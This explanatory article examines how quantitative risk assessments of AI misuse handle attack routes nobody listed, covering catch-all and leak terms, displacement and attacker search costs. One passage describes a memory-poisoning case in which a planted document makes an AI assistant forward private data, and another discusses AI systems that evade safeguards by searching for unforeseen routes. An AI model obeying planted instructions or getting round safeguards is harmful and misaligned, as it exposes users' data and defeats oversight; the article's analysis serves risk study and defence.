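# Estimating AI risk from attack routes that no one has listed

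## Risk estimates, missing routes and attackers who choose

Quantitative risk assessment means estimating, in numbers, how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and aerospace in the middle of the twentieth century. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups adapted it to artificial intelligence, mainly to the danger that someone uses an AI system to mount a cyberattack or build a weapon. The resulting figure adds up the risk from the cases the assessors listed. But an attack may follow a route (a sequence of steps from a starting position to a harm) that nobody listed. The remainder is the share of the total risk that comes from these unlisted routes. It is hard to estimate because nobody has described the routes, and harder still when an attacker is looking for routes the defender has missed.

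### From scenarios to a total

The standard definition of risk in this tradition comes from two risk consultants, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

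R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨s_N, p_N, x_N⟩}

They warn against shortening this to "probability times consequence", which would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as equal. They prefer a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. A fuller version of the definition also gives each scenario a probability distribution over how often it would occur, since the assessor seldom knows the frequency.

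Risk in this sense depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a case from Los Angeles, where some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If anyone had asked him whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not.

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams that help analysts turn a scenario into a probability. A fault tree starts from the outcome they want to avoid, such as damage to a reactor core, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures where any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and moves forward, branching at each safety system according to whether that system works. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Nuclear Regulatory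 Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both.

For AI the most fully worked version comes from the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They break the probability of success into steps, because an expert can judge a single step more easily than a whole attack; *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes the same kind of decomposition a basic principle. If a route needs k steps in a row, its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k. If a scenario offers K independent alternative routes with success probabilities P₁ to P_K, the probability that at least one works is

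1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − P_K).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attacker can get into a company's network by deceiving an employee (probability 0.3) or by exploiting a software flaw (0.2). He tries both, and once inside he must get malicious code to run (0.5). His chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, and his chance of completing the attack is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. With 50 attempts a year and $2 million lost per success, the expected loss is $22 million a year.

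Suppose there is also a third way in that the assessors never thought of, such as a supplier's software update, with a success probability of 0.6. The chance of getting in rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.776, and the expected loss to $38.8 million. Leaving a route off the list is equivalent to giving it a success probability of zero, so if the other numbers are right, the omission can only lower the estimate.

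The lists are short compared with what they have to cover. Murray and colleagues classify cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, and their example categories allow 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, models nine scenarios that its authors refined with four cybersecurity experts. Many of the 560 combinations are implausible (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded military targets, for example), and each of the nine scenarios represents a wider class, so the coverage is better than nine in 560, though nobody knows by how much.

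### Uncertainty about what is missing

Nuclear regulation has the clearest vocabulary for this gap. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a document on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, first separates randomness in the world from gaps in the analyst's knowledge. It then divides those gaps into three types.

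- Parameter uncertainty concerns the values that go into the risk model. A pump's failure rate is an example, since analysts may have only a handful of failures to estimate it from. They express the doubt as a probability distribution over the value.
- Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way of representing some part of the system, such as how the seals of a reactor coolant pump behave once cooling is lost. Analysts usually pick one representation and then test how far the result moves under another.
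- Completeness uncertainty concerns contributors to the risk that the model does not contain at all.

In the invented cyberattack, doubt about whether deceiving an employee works 30% or 50% of the time is parameter uncertainty. Doubt about whether the two listed ways in are independent, when both depend on the attacker's skill, is model uncertainty. The supplier's update is an example of completeness uncertainty, because it is a way in that the list omits.

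The distinction matters in practice because the error bars on a published estimate usually cover only the first type. Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range. They then fit distributions to the answers and run repeated random draws through the risk model. They point out that the resulting spread reflects the experts' uncertainty "within the bounds of the model". A narrow interval is therefore compatible with a large remainder, and more expert time spent on the listed steps may narrow the interval further without changing the remainder.

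Completeness uncertainty covers both omissions that analysts know about and omissions that nobody has recognised. A known omission might be a missing earthquake analysis for a plant, or the effects of ageing, for which analysts may lack an agreed method. Drouin and colleagues explain that analysts can address known omissions by extending the model or calculating a conservative upper limit for the missing item. Neither is possible for an unrecognised omission, so the regulator relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

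Soon after the Reactor Safety Study appeared, critics argued that any list of scenarios is finite while the things that can go wrong are not, so the worry lies with the scenarios nobody has thought of. The objection has more force for AI. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can largely specify in advance how a system fails, and that general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended environments fit this assumption poorly. The companies that build these systems had not committed to looking for unlisted risks either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every provider between 0 and 10% on its criterion for identifying new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 came closest to a commitment by indicating that red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, might reveal some.

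### Random gaps and chosen gaps

Assessors may be able to estimate the risk from unlisted attack routes without knowing what those routes are. An insurer can price cover for next year's fires without knowing where they will start. The same reasoning applies to attacks only under an assumption that assessors seldom write down.

Let each unlisted route r contribute λ_r × p_r × x_r to the annual risk, where λ_r is the number of times a year that someone or something takes the route, p_r is the probability that this leads to harm, and x_r is the resulting damage. The random-remainder assumption is that λ_r for every unlisted route does not depend on which routes the defender has listed or defended. If that holds, the past record is a fair guide to the risk from unlisted routes, even though nobody can describe them, and reducing the risk from a listed route reduces the total risk by the same amount.

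The assumption is reasonable for machinery, because leaving a failure mode out of the fault tree does not make a pump fail more often. The standard models that Drouin and colleagues describe treat initiating events and equipment failures as random occurrences at a constant rate. Kaplan and Garrick extend the same treatment to an "other" category for scenarios that no one has thought of yet.

The rival assumption, adversarial selection, is that an attacker compares the routes he can find and takes the one that would serve him best against the present defences. The rates λ_r are then no longer fixed, and they concentrate on the route attackers judge best. That route is disproportionately likely to be unlisted, because defenders work on the listed routes and so lower the probability of success there. Hardening a listed route can therefore send the attacker to an unlisted one, a shift known as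 displacement, so that the remainder grows while the published estimate falls. The past record also becomes much less useful, because it shows what attackers did against older defences.

Existing AI risk models can represent an attacker's choices, but only among listed routes. Murray and colleagues use a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one option rules out the others, such as when someone stealing data must choose between a covert network channel and an insider with a USB stick. Jackson and colleagues also note that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence, whereas real attackers change tactics as defences change.

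A small calculation shows how far apart the two assumptions can be. Suppose there are n unlisted routes, and that their success probabilities are independent draws, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A route taken at random succeeds half the time on average. For the best of the n, note that all of them fall below some value x with probability xⁿ. The expected value of the highest is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or

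n/(n + 1).

With nine unlisted routes, the random-remainder assumption gives a success probability of 0.5 and adversarial selection gives 0.9. The routes and their probabilities are the same in both cases.

Few attackers can examine every route, though. An attacker who can examine only k of the n routes and takes the best of them succeeds with expected probability k/(k + 1).

| Routes the attacker examines | Expected success on the best one |
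|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

The formula no longer contains n, so an attacker who can examine three routes does equally well whether the defender has left nine gaps or nine hundred. Search effort therefore matters as much as the number of gaps. The first few routes he examines help him most. Going from one route to two adds about 0.17 to his chances, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01.

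The even spread is a simplifying assumption that limits the benefit of choosing, because the best route can never be more than twice as good as the average. Suppose instead that one unlisted route in a hundred always works and the rest never do. A random choice succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who examines 100 routes finds a working one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, and one who examines 300 does so with probability about 95%. When good routes are rare, an estimate based on the average can be too low by a factor of sixty or more.

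Two simplifications, however, make the calculation overstate how much an attacker gains by choosing a route. First, it assumes he knows exactly how likely each route is to succeed. If he judges badly, his chance of success falls somewhere between that of the average route and that of the best. Second, it treats the routes as independent. If they all depend on the same safeguard failing, their success probabilities move together, and in the extreme case the best route is no better than the average one.

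### Misusers and misaligned systems

AI risk estimates deal with two kinds of adversary. One is a person or group that misuses an AI model, such as a criminal gang or a terrorist organisation. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, place this case under threat modelling, the branch of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who specifically intends harm. Adversarial selection clearly applies to such people, within the limits of their time, money and skill. AI assistance loosens those limits. Murray and colleagues expect AI models to let attackers do some things more skilfully and at much greater scope and scale. If those things include probing for weak points, k rises. The technology being assessed may therefore move the attacker down the table above.

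The other adversary is an AI model that pursues aims its operators did not set, which is usually classed as loss of control. Jackson and colleagues include systems that purposefully evade safeguards in this category. Assessors have much less evidence for this case, since there is no historical record and, as Murray and colleagues note, no baseline of similar events without AI. Adversarial selection applies even if the system intends no harm, as long as a safeguard stands between it and its aim and it searches for a way round. If an AI system makes a mistake without any such search, the random-remainder assumption may still be adequate.

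Assessors have five main ways of handling the risk from unlisted routes. They can leave these routes out of the total, arguing that they add little over the period in question. They can add a catch-all term to the risk model, an explicit entry that gives everything not listed its own probability. They can make a completeness adjustment, which means asking experts how much the list has missed and correcting the total accordingly. They can build an attacker-defender model, in which the attacker chooses a route in response to the defences he sees or expects. Or they can calculate a worst case instead of a best estimate, either over all the probability distributions they cannot rule out or at a bottleneck, a step that every route to the harm must pass through.

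## Whether unlisted routes are few enough to leave out

The simplest way to handle unlisted routes is to choose the listed ones carefully and leave the rest out of the total. SaferAI's method does this. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk models do not contain every path to a successful attack, and for simplicity they set the term that would normally represent the missing paths to zero. How much this distorts the estimate depends on how much risk lies outside the list today and how readily attackers switch to unlisted routes when the listed ones become harder.

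### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

SaferAI's method has six steps. Assessors choose scenarios, break each one into factors they can estimate, and estimate those factors for attackers who get no real help from AI. They then pick indicators of AI capability (in practice, scores on benchmark tests), estimate how each factor changes as the scores rise, and combine everything into a distribution of annual harm. The first two steps largely determine what the estimate leaves out, since the other four only quantify the scenarios already chosen.

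Murray and colleagues choose scenarios by combining three existing classifications. The research organisation RAND ranks offensive cyber operations from OC1, hobbyist efforts, to OC5, the top-priority operations of the most capable states. American and British agencies publish lists of critical sectors such as healthcare and defence. Seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service, come from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Combining the five levels of attacker, the 16 sectors on the American list and the seven types of attack gives the 560 combinations mentioned earlier.

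*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes how the team narrowed the possible scenarios to a workable set of nine. They sorted the sectors into four kinds of target and replaced the seven attack types with fuller sequences, because a type such as phishing is only one step of an attack. They favoured scenarios that have been common in the past and removed unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

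| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Data-rich or financially attractive organisations | Social engineering and fraudulent business email |
| OC2 | Same | Data theft with purchased credentials, then extortion |
| OC2 | Same | Phishing and information-stealing malware |
| OC3 | Same | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small enterprise | Ransomware through a public-facing application |
| OC3 | Large enterprise | Ransomware through a public-facing application |
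| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage of industrial control systems |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

Sorting the sectors into four groups is enough to cut the number of combinations from 560 to 140 without changing the attacks, so that number is a poor measure of coverage. Coverage depends on the share of expected harm that falls within the nine scenarios and the classes they represent.

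The selection rules affect the remainder differently. Dropping a near-duplicate does no damage if assessors count its harm under the scenario they keep. Dropping scenarios where AI adds little makes sense for a study of what AI adds, but the result then understates the total. The realism rule is the most doubtful of the four because it relies on a judgment about what attackers can do, which AI may change. For example, the team removed attacks by hobbyists on critical infrastructure, but a hobbyist with a capable AI system might manage one. The paired scenarios in the table partly address this problem by letting the team test whether AI helps a given class of attacker take on larger and better-defended targets.

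The rule about past prevalence bears most directly on unlisted routes. Murray and colleagues accept that it biased their selection towards historically common scenarios. In their general method, they also tell assessors to look for scenarios that AI makes possible for the first time, but novelty is not one of the four rules they used to choose the nine cyber scenarios.

### Why the remainder might be small

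There is a good case for leaving the remainder out, partly because an estimate can include a route that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues point out that an expert who judges whether a state-backed group will get into a network draws on implicit knowledge of how often such attempts succeed, by whatever method. Splitting the question into specific methods forces assessors to name them, and they will inevitably miss some. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how. For the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown, they keep steps such as initial access whole in the cyber models.

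In the invented example from the previous section, two listed ways into a network gave an attacker a 44% chance of getting in, and an unlisted third way raised it to 77.6%. Had the assessors started from records of how often attackers got into similar networks, they would have estimated about 77.6% without knowing that the third way existed. An estimate based on observed outcomes therefore leaves out less risk than the number of missing routes suggests. This holds only while attackers keep using the routes at their past rates.

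Time also limits how many scenarios can be modeled. Murray and colleagues found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, so the team covered fewer scenarios in more depth. One risk model can take a panel of specialists up to a month of part-time work. At that pace, a single panel would need nearly 47 years to cover all 560 combinations, and the models would be out of date long before it finished.

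A detailed scenario also gives a reviewer something definite to check. In one test, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, having secretly falsified three of them along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, although it comes from one expert and three numbers. The test also covered only wrong numbers within a scenario, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice that a scenario was missing.

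Experts have suggested that AI could lead to wholly new kinds of attack, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-driven computer worm. The main argument for leaving such attacks out, made by Murray and colleagues, is that they probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is plausible for much of cybercrime. A gang that earns a living from ransomware has little reason to abandon it for something untried, and assessors can add a new kind of attack at the next revision.

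Murray and colleagues give no figure for "fairly small", however, and a small share of attacks can cause a large share of the harm. Suppose familiar attacks cause $1 billion of damage a year, and each year there is a 1% chance of a novel attack that causes $50 billion. The novel attack adds $500 million to the expected annual loss, a third of the new total, yet nobody would see it in 99 years out of 100. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme losses account for much of the average (a "fat tail"), and they recommend modelling such risks separately.

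The argument also covers only part of what the list omits. Many of the combinations the team dropped are familiar but uncommon. These are known omissions in the sense used in nuclear regulation, so assessors could at least put an upper limit on the risk they add. That risk does not depend on how quickly novel attacks appear.

The cyber models estimate the risk from the AI systems available at the time and the risk at "saturation", the point where AI can reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The 12-month horizon also fits the first set of estimates better than the second. Seven of the nine scenarios showed higher risk with the AI of the time than without it, and the estimates rose again at saturation. But the saturation estimates apply a list drawn from past attacks to attackers with much better tools than anyone had when those attacks took place. The report recommends against using its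 exact numbers for decisions yet.

### Scanning the system for hazards

Assessors can also search more widely so that fewer routes go unlisted. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, concedes that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. The paper argues that an assessment can rarely cover a wide range of threats and also study each one in depth. It chooses breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

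The scan begins with the AI system, whereas SaferAI's selection begins with attackers and their targets. Assessors work through four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning;
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry;
- affordances, meaning the inputs, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, the parts of society and nature that could suffer harm.

Each category divides into finer levels, down to individual hazards. For every item, assessors ask what harm becomes possible if it reaches its highest plausible level while everything else stays fixed. They consider both harm that the system causes by doing something well and harm that it causes by failing. They also trace causes forwards from a feature of the system and backwards from an outcome such as a power-grid failure.

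In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant stores outside documents for later use, and someone plants one that contains hidden instructions. Weeks later the assistant retrieves it while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and forwards private data to an outsider. An assessor who starts from known criminal groups and their usual targets could easily overlook this route. An assessor who uses the scan is more likely to notice it, because they have to consider what could go wrong with the assistant's ability to take in documents.

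The scan also has limits. In the deeper versions, assessors check how pairs of items interact, and 40 items already form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. For combinations of three or more, the paper recommends cataloguing threats that people already know or can think up, so the scan again relies on a list. Assessors also decide when they have looked at an item long enough, though they must write down their reasons. The scan should find more hazards than an unstructured search would, but nobody has shown how many more. The paper leaves studies of how many hazards the scan catches to future work, and its workbook was still in early user testing.

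The two methods also report their results differently, so leaving out a scenario affects them differently. SaferAI's method adds up expected damage within each scenario and can combine scenarios in the same way. The scan places each scenario in a severity band and a likelihood band, with most likelihood bands covering a factor of ten or more, and then reports the highest risk level that any scenario reaches. If an assessor has an 80% chance of finding any given scenario, the sum will be 20% too low on average, while the maximum will be exactly right 80% of the time.

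Leaving out minor scenarios therefore has little effect on the maximum. But an attacker who looks for weak points tends to make the missing scenario the worst one, in which case the maximum is too low. The maximum also hides how risks add up. If ten independent scenarios each have odds of 1 in 1,000, the odds that at least one occurs are about 1 in 100, yet the highest single likelihood is still 1 in 1,000. The paper advises assessors to allow an "ample buffer" for risks that nobody has recognised, but doesn't specify how large it should be.

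### Lower bounds and thresholds

Jackson and colleagues report a more basic objection from a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling: if the chosen scenarios cover only a fraction of the possible harm, many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can still help people find the dominant attack paths or compare defences, but it is much less suitable for setting a risk threshold or assuring anyone that a system is safe.

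A list of scenarios can show that a system is too dangerous, but it can never show by itself that one is safe enough. Let L be the estimated risk from listed routes, U the risk from unlisted routes, and T the most risk that a regulator will accept. The total risk is L + U, and U cannot be negative. If L is correct and exceeds T, the total also exceeds T, so the regulator can safely refuse approval. If L is below T, the regulator cannot tell from L alone whether the total is acceptable, because U could take it above T.

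The sides in this dispute overlap, since several members of SaferAI and the hazard scan's lead author helped to write the workshop report. The report finds no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where classifications of attacks are relatively mature. It also challenges the 12-month argument. Because attackers and defenders change their practices from month to month, the report expresses doubt that one representative attack chain can cover even a year of risk.

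Murray and colleagues do propose a way to use their scenarios for thresholds. Assessors would work out how a modelled scenario relates to the broader class it represents and scale the overall limit down to match. If a scenario accounts for 5% of the harm and the overall limit is $1 billion a year, the scenario's own limit is $50 million a year.

A ratio that was correct when assessors measured it can become wrong once defenders act on the result. Suppose the true total harm is $1.2 billion and the modelled scenario causes 5% of it, or $60 million, and both figures are over their limits. Defenders concentrate on that scenario and cut its harm to $20 million. Using the same ratio, assessors now estimate the total at $20 million ÷ 0.05 = $400 million, well inside the limit. The true total is still $1.16 billion, because nothing else has improved, and it is higher if some of the attackers have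 moved elsewhere. To keep using the ratio, assessors would have to measure it again after every important defence, which requires an estimate of the harm outside the modelled scenario.

Comparing defences seems safer, since the remainder cancels out if it is the same under each defence. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about using several risk models together, which is that two models can disagree about the amount of damage and still agree on which measure works best. Displacement can make this comparison wrong too. Suppose a listed route gets 100 attacks a year, each with a 50% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, for an expected loss of $50 million. One defence cuts the success rate on that route to 10%. The other leaves every success rate unchanged but cuts the damage from a successful attack on any route by 40%.

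The estimate favours the first defence, with a loss of $10 million against $30 million. But suppose an unlisted route succeeds 40% of the time, and a fraction d of the attackers switch to it when the listed route closes. The loss under the first defence is then

$10 million × (1 − d) + $40 million × d = $10 million + $30 million × d.

If more than two-thirds of them switch, the second defence is better. Even if all of them switch, the loss still falls from $50 million to $40 million. Displacement can therefore change which defence is better without making either one useless. But attackers who cannot tell which targets have the new defence may also avoid undefended ones, in which case the estimate understates the benefit.

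### When searching pays

In the example above, the attackers already knew a second-best route. Often they would have to find one first, and whether they try depends on how difficult the search is. So that difficulty largely determines whether assessors can ignore unlisted routes.

Suppose, as in the previous section, that the success probabilities of unlisted routes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An attacker already has a route that succeeds with probability p. Success is worth V to him, and examining another route costs c. The new route will be better than his present one with probability 1 − p, and when it is better, the improvement averages (1 − p)/2. Examining it is therefore worth

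V × (1 − p)²/2

to him on average. He keeps searching while this exceeds c, and stops once he holds a route whose success probability is at least

p* = 1 − √(2c/V).

If he starts with no route that good, he examines 1/(1 − p*) routes on average, and the one he chooses has an average success probability of (1 + p*)/2. The table shows the results for a prize of $1 million.

| Cost of examining one route | Success probability at which he stops | Routes examined on average | Average success of the chosen route |
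|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.78 |
| $10,000 | 0.86 | 7.1 | 0.93 |
| $1,000 | 0.96 | 22.4 | 0.98 |

Leaving out the unlisted routes is reasonable for some of the cases in this table. If examining a route costs $100,000 and a listed route already succeeds 60% of the time, the attacker has no reason to look for unlisted routes, even though they exist. If the cost falls to $10,000, the same attacker starts searching, although the defender has done nothing and no new weakness has appeared.

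He also starts searching if the defender hardens the listed route. Suppose its success rate falls from 60% to 10% while examining a route still costs $100,000. He now searches until he finds a route with a success rate above 55%, and his average success rate rises to 78%, so hardening the listed route has made a successful attack more likely. The attacker is worse off too, because he expects to gain about $553,000 after paying for the search, compared with $600,000 from the old route. Some attackers would give up at that point, which benefits the defender. But among attackers who carry on, the harm rises while the estimate based on the listed route falls by five-sixths.

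Like the earlier calculation, this one assumes independent routes and perfect judgment. It also assumes that the attacker never runs out of routes. Real attackers risk detection while they search, which makes searching less worthwhile. Still, comparing the prize with the effort and risk of searching suggests that a short list is least reliable for espionage and infrastructure sabotage, where targets are valuable, defences are stronger and attackers have the resources to search. Ransomware against small businesses combines modest prizes with many poorly defended targets, so attackers can keep using their existing methods.

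AI makes it easier to search for attack routes. Jackson and colleagues include finding software vulnerabilities among the capabilities that AI systems are rapidly acquiring. Murray and colleagues expect that AI could let attackers overcome previously sufficient defences just by trying more things more often. In the nine cyber models, initial access was one of the three attack stages where AI helped most, although results varied widely within each stage.

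Benchmark scores give a rough sense of the change. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-4o solved 12.5% in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in 2025, and its successor Claude 4.5 Sonnet 60%. BountyBench is closer to a search for new routes, because models must detect, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 5% of the BountyBench tasks in February 2025, and an OpenAI coding agent solved up to 12.5%. If the two scores are comparable and each attempt costs the same, the expected number of attempts per success falls from 20 to 8, so each success costs 60% less.

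These figures describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a starting point for estimating what attackers can use now. Every benchmark task also contains a flaw that someone has already found, whereas a real attacker may spend money searching systems that have none. Participants in the workshop saw more promise in open-ended tests such as the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI system has to attack.

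Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses first, so easier searching does not necessarily favour the attacker. But it makes past behaviour a worse guide for both sides, and SaferAI relies heavily on past behaviour to select its scenarios.

In loss-of-control scenarios, the searcher may be the AI system itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* warns that the system may discover and exploit ways of failing its designers did not know about. Such a system may need very few resources to try each route, which puts it near the bottom of the table.

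### Data that would settle the dispute

Existing records are not detailed enough to measure how much of the risk the lists miss. Jackson and colleagues note that incident reports often record that an attack happened but not which tools the attacker used, and that public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI was involved. Damage estimates for the same kinds of incident vary widely between sources. The records are also becoming less useful as a baseline, because attackers are adopting AI in ways outsiders cannot see, which will make it harder to know what they would have achieved without it.

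The most direct test would be to publish a list of scenarios in advance and later sort every serious incident into listed and unlisted. If none of n incidents fell outside the list, assessors could be 95% confident that the true share of unlisted incidents was below about 3/n, provided the incidents were a fair sample. That limit would be about 5% for 60 incidents and 1% for 300. Assessors would also have to weight incidents by damage, since a single unlisted catastrophe could do more damage than hundreds of listed attacks. A few years without an unlisted incident would support leaving out ordinary losses from unlisted routes, but would be little evidence about rare, extreme ones.

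SaferAI's own proposals for validation would test its estimates for listed scenarios. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions before experiments that compare people working with and without AI. One of their models also predicts that ransomware attacks per attacker will increase substantially once AI masters BountyBench, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. If the increase appeared, it would support the numbers for that scenario but leave the size of the remainder as uncertain as before.

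To measure displacement, researchers would instead need to record attacks on hardened targets, on similar targets without the new defence, and by other methods, both before and after the defence is introduced. They would need to follow the same attackers where possible, because a fall in attacks on one target could mean that the attackers moved, gave up or went unnoticed. The share that moved would give a value for d, which must exceed two-thirds in the example above to change the choice of defence.

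To measure search cost, testers could give skilled attackers a fixed budget, with and without AI, to look for working routes missing from a list the testers had sealed beforehand, and then calculate the cost of each new route found. If that cost stayed high compared with the value of the target, even for attackers with the best available AI, that would be good evidence for leaving unlisted routes out of the estimate. If it fell with each new generation of models, an estimate built on last year's common attacks would become less reliable each time, even if every number in it was correct.

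## Adding an explicit term for everything not listed

Assessors who cannot show that unlisted routes are rare can add a catch-all term for them to the risk model. This makes the list formally complete, because every route is then either listed or part of "everything else". The term is hard to estimate. Past attacks and deliberate testing both provide evidence, but the usual methods of estimating the term from that evidence assume that future attackers will behave like a random sample of past ones.

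### The "other" category

Kaplan and Garrick proposed a catch-all term in reply to the critics of the Reactor Safety Study. They point out that each line of a scenario list is already a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes. Analysts can therefore add one more category that contains every scenario not on the list. Kaplan and Garrick admit that this looks like a logical trick, but they think it is useful because it replaces an open-ended worry about what the analysts have missed with a probability that the analysts can try to estimate.

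They also reject the conclusion that incomplete lists are a reason not to build reactors. Any alternative will have unlisted scenarios too, so incompleteness alone cannot favour one option over another. That reply is weaker when one option is much less familiar. Engineers have had many decades to learn how coal-fired power stations fail, so a list for a new AI system probably has larger gaps.

Kaplan and Garrick estimate how often scenarios in this category occur by using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Analysts always have at least one piece of evidence, that no scenario in the category has happened yet. Let φ be the true frequency of such scenarios per year. If φ is constant, the probability of T years without one is e^(−φT). Analysts multiply the initial probability of each value of φ by this figure and rescale the results to add up to one. High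 frequencies lose the most probability because they make a long period without such a scenario unlikely.

The arithmetic is simple if analysts start with an exponential distribution for φ, which makes small values the most likely. If the initial average is one event in M years, the average after T years without an event is one event in M + T years.

| Initial estimate | Estimate after 40 quiet years |
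|---|---|
| Once a year | Once in 41 years |
| Once in 10 years | Once in 50 years |
| Once in 100 years | Once in 140 years |
| Once in 10,000 years | Once in 10,040 years |

Forty years without a surprise are strong evidence against frequent surprises but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaplan and Garrick get more evidence by pooling the experience of similar plants. A hundred plants with 40 such years each would lower the last estimate to once in 14,000 years per plant. Assessors of AI have far less experience to pool, and experience with a system from two years ago may not apply to a current one. Their result therefore depends mostly on the initial estimate, and people tend to underestimate the likelihood of a category labelled "all other problems".

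The evidence itself is also flawed. Kaplan and Garrick note that the category has a count of zero at every plant, because analysts would have listed any scenario that had occurred. The count therefore stays at zero however often surprises happen. If a plant has four unforeseen accidents in 40 years and analysts list each one afterwards, the category still shows no accidents. Counting against the original list would give four surprises, or one every ten years. The future rate is probably lower than that, since each addition leaves fewer scenarios unlisted, but a count of zero misses all four accidents. Checking incidents against a list published in advance, as the previous section suggested, avoids this error.

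### The leak term

In a Bayesian network, analysts draw events as points in a diagram and give each event a probability that depends on its causes. SaferAI's risk models take this form. Where any one of several causes is enough, the model uses the OR gate introduced earlier, whose formula in shorter notation is 1 − ∏(1 − p_j). Here p_j is the probability that cause j produces the outcome and ∏ means multiplying over all the listed causes. The leak term, λ, is the probability that the outcome occurs although no listed cause produced it. (It is a probability, unlike the yearly attack rates λ_r used earlier.) The outcome now fails to occur only if every listed cause fails and nothing unlisted produces it either, so its probability is

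1 − (1 − λ)∏(1 − p_j).

Suppose two listed routes succeed with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, and defenders then harden both until each succeeds with probability 0.01.

| | No leak | Leak of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 0.145 | 0.188 |
| After hardening | 0.020 | 0.069 |

Hardening appears to remove 86% of the risk when the leak term is left out, but only 63% when it is included. The leak adds fairly little to the total before the defenders act, but afterwards it accounts for about 70% of the remaining risk. Further work on the listed routes cannot bring the total below 0.05. Even a rough leak term can therefore change what defenders spend money on next.

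An AND gate can have a leak too. In the invented cyberattack from the first section, the attacker succeeded 22% of the time by getting into the network and then running malicious code. But he might do the damage without running any code, for example by using an employee's account. If that adds a leak of 0.05, his chance of success becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.22, or about 26%.

Murray and colleagues set this term to zero at both kinds of gate. Including it would take one more number per gate. They could also give the leak a distribution and sample it along with everything else, so that the published interval would reflect some of the doubt about missing routes. In the example above, a leak between 0 and 0.10 puts the risk after hardening between 0.020 and 0.118.

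A gate needs a leak only where assessors have split a step into specific methods. An expert's estimate for a whole step already covers methods that nobody named, so adding a leak there would count those methods twice.

Keeping the leak fixed also relies on the random-remainder assumption. In the table, the leak is 0.05 both before and after hardening, which assumes that attackers who find the listed routes closed are no more likely than before to look for others.

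### A clean record

The simplest evidence about the leak is a series of attempts in which no unlisted route worked. Suppose testers make n independent attempts, and let q be the probability that any one of them succeeds by an unlisted route. The probability of a clean record is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n,

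because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the limit that the previous section applied to incident records.

Using this limit at every gate would inflate the total, so assessors should not enter it in the model as a best estimate. If they considered every value of q equally likely beforehand, their expected value for q after n clean attempts would be 1/(n + 2), about a third of the limit.

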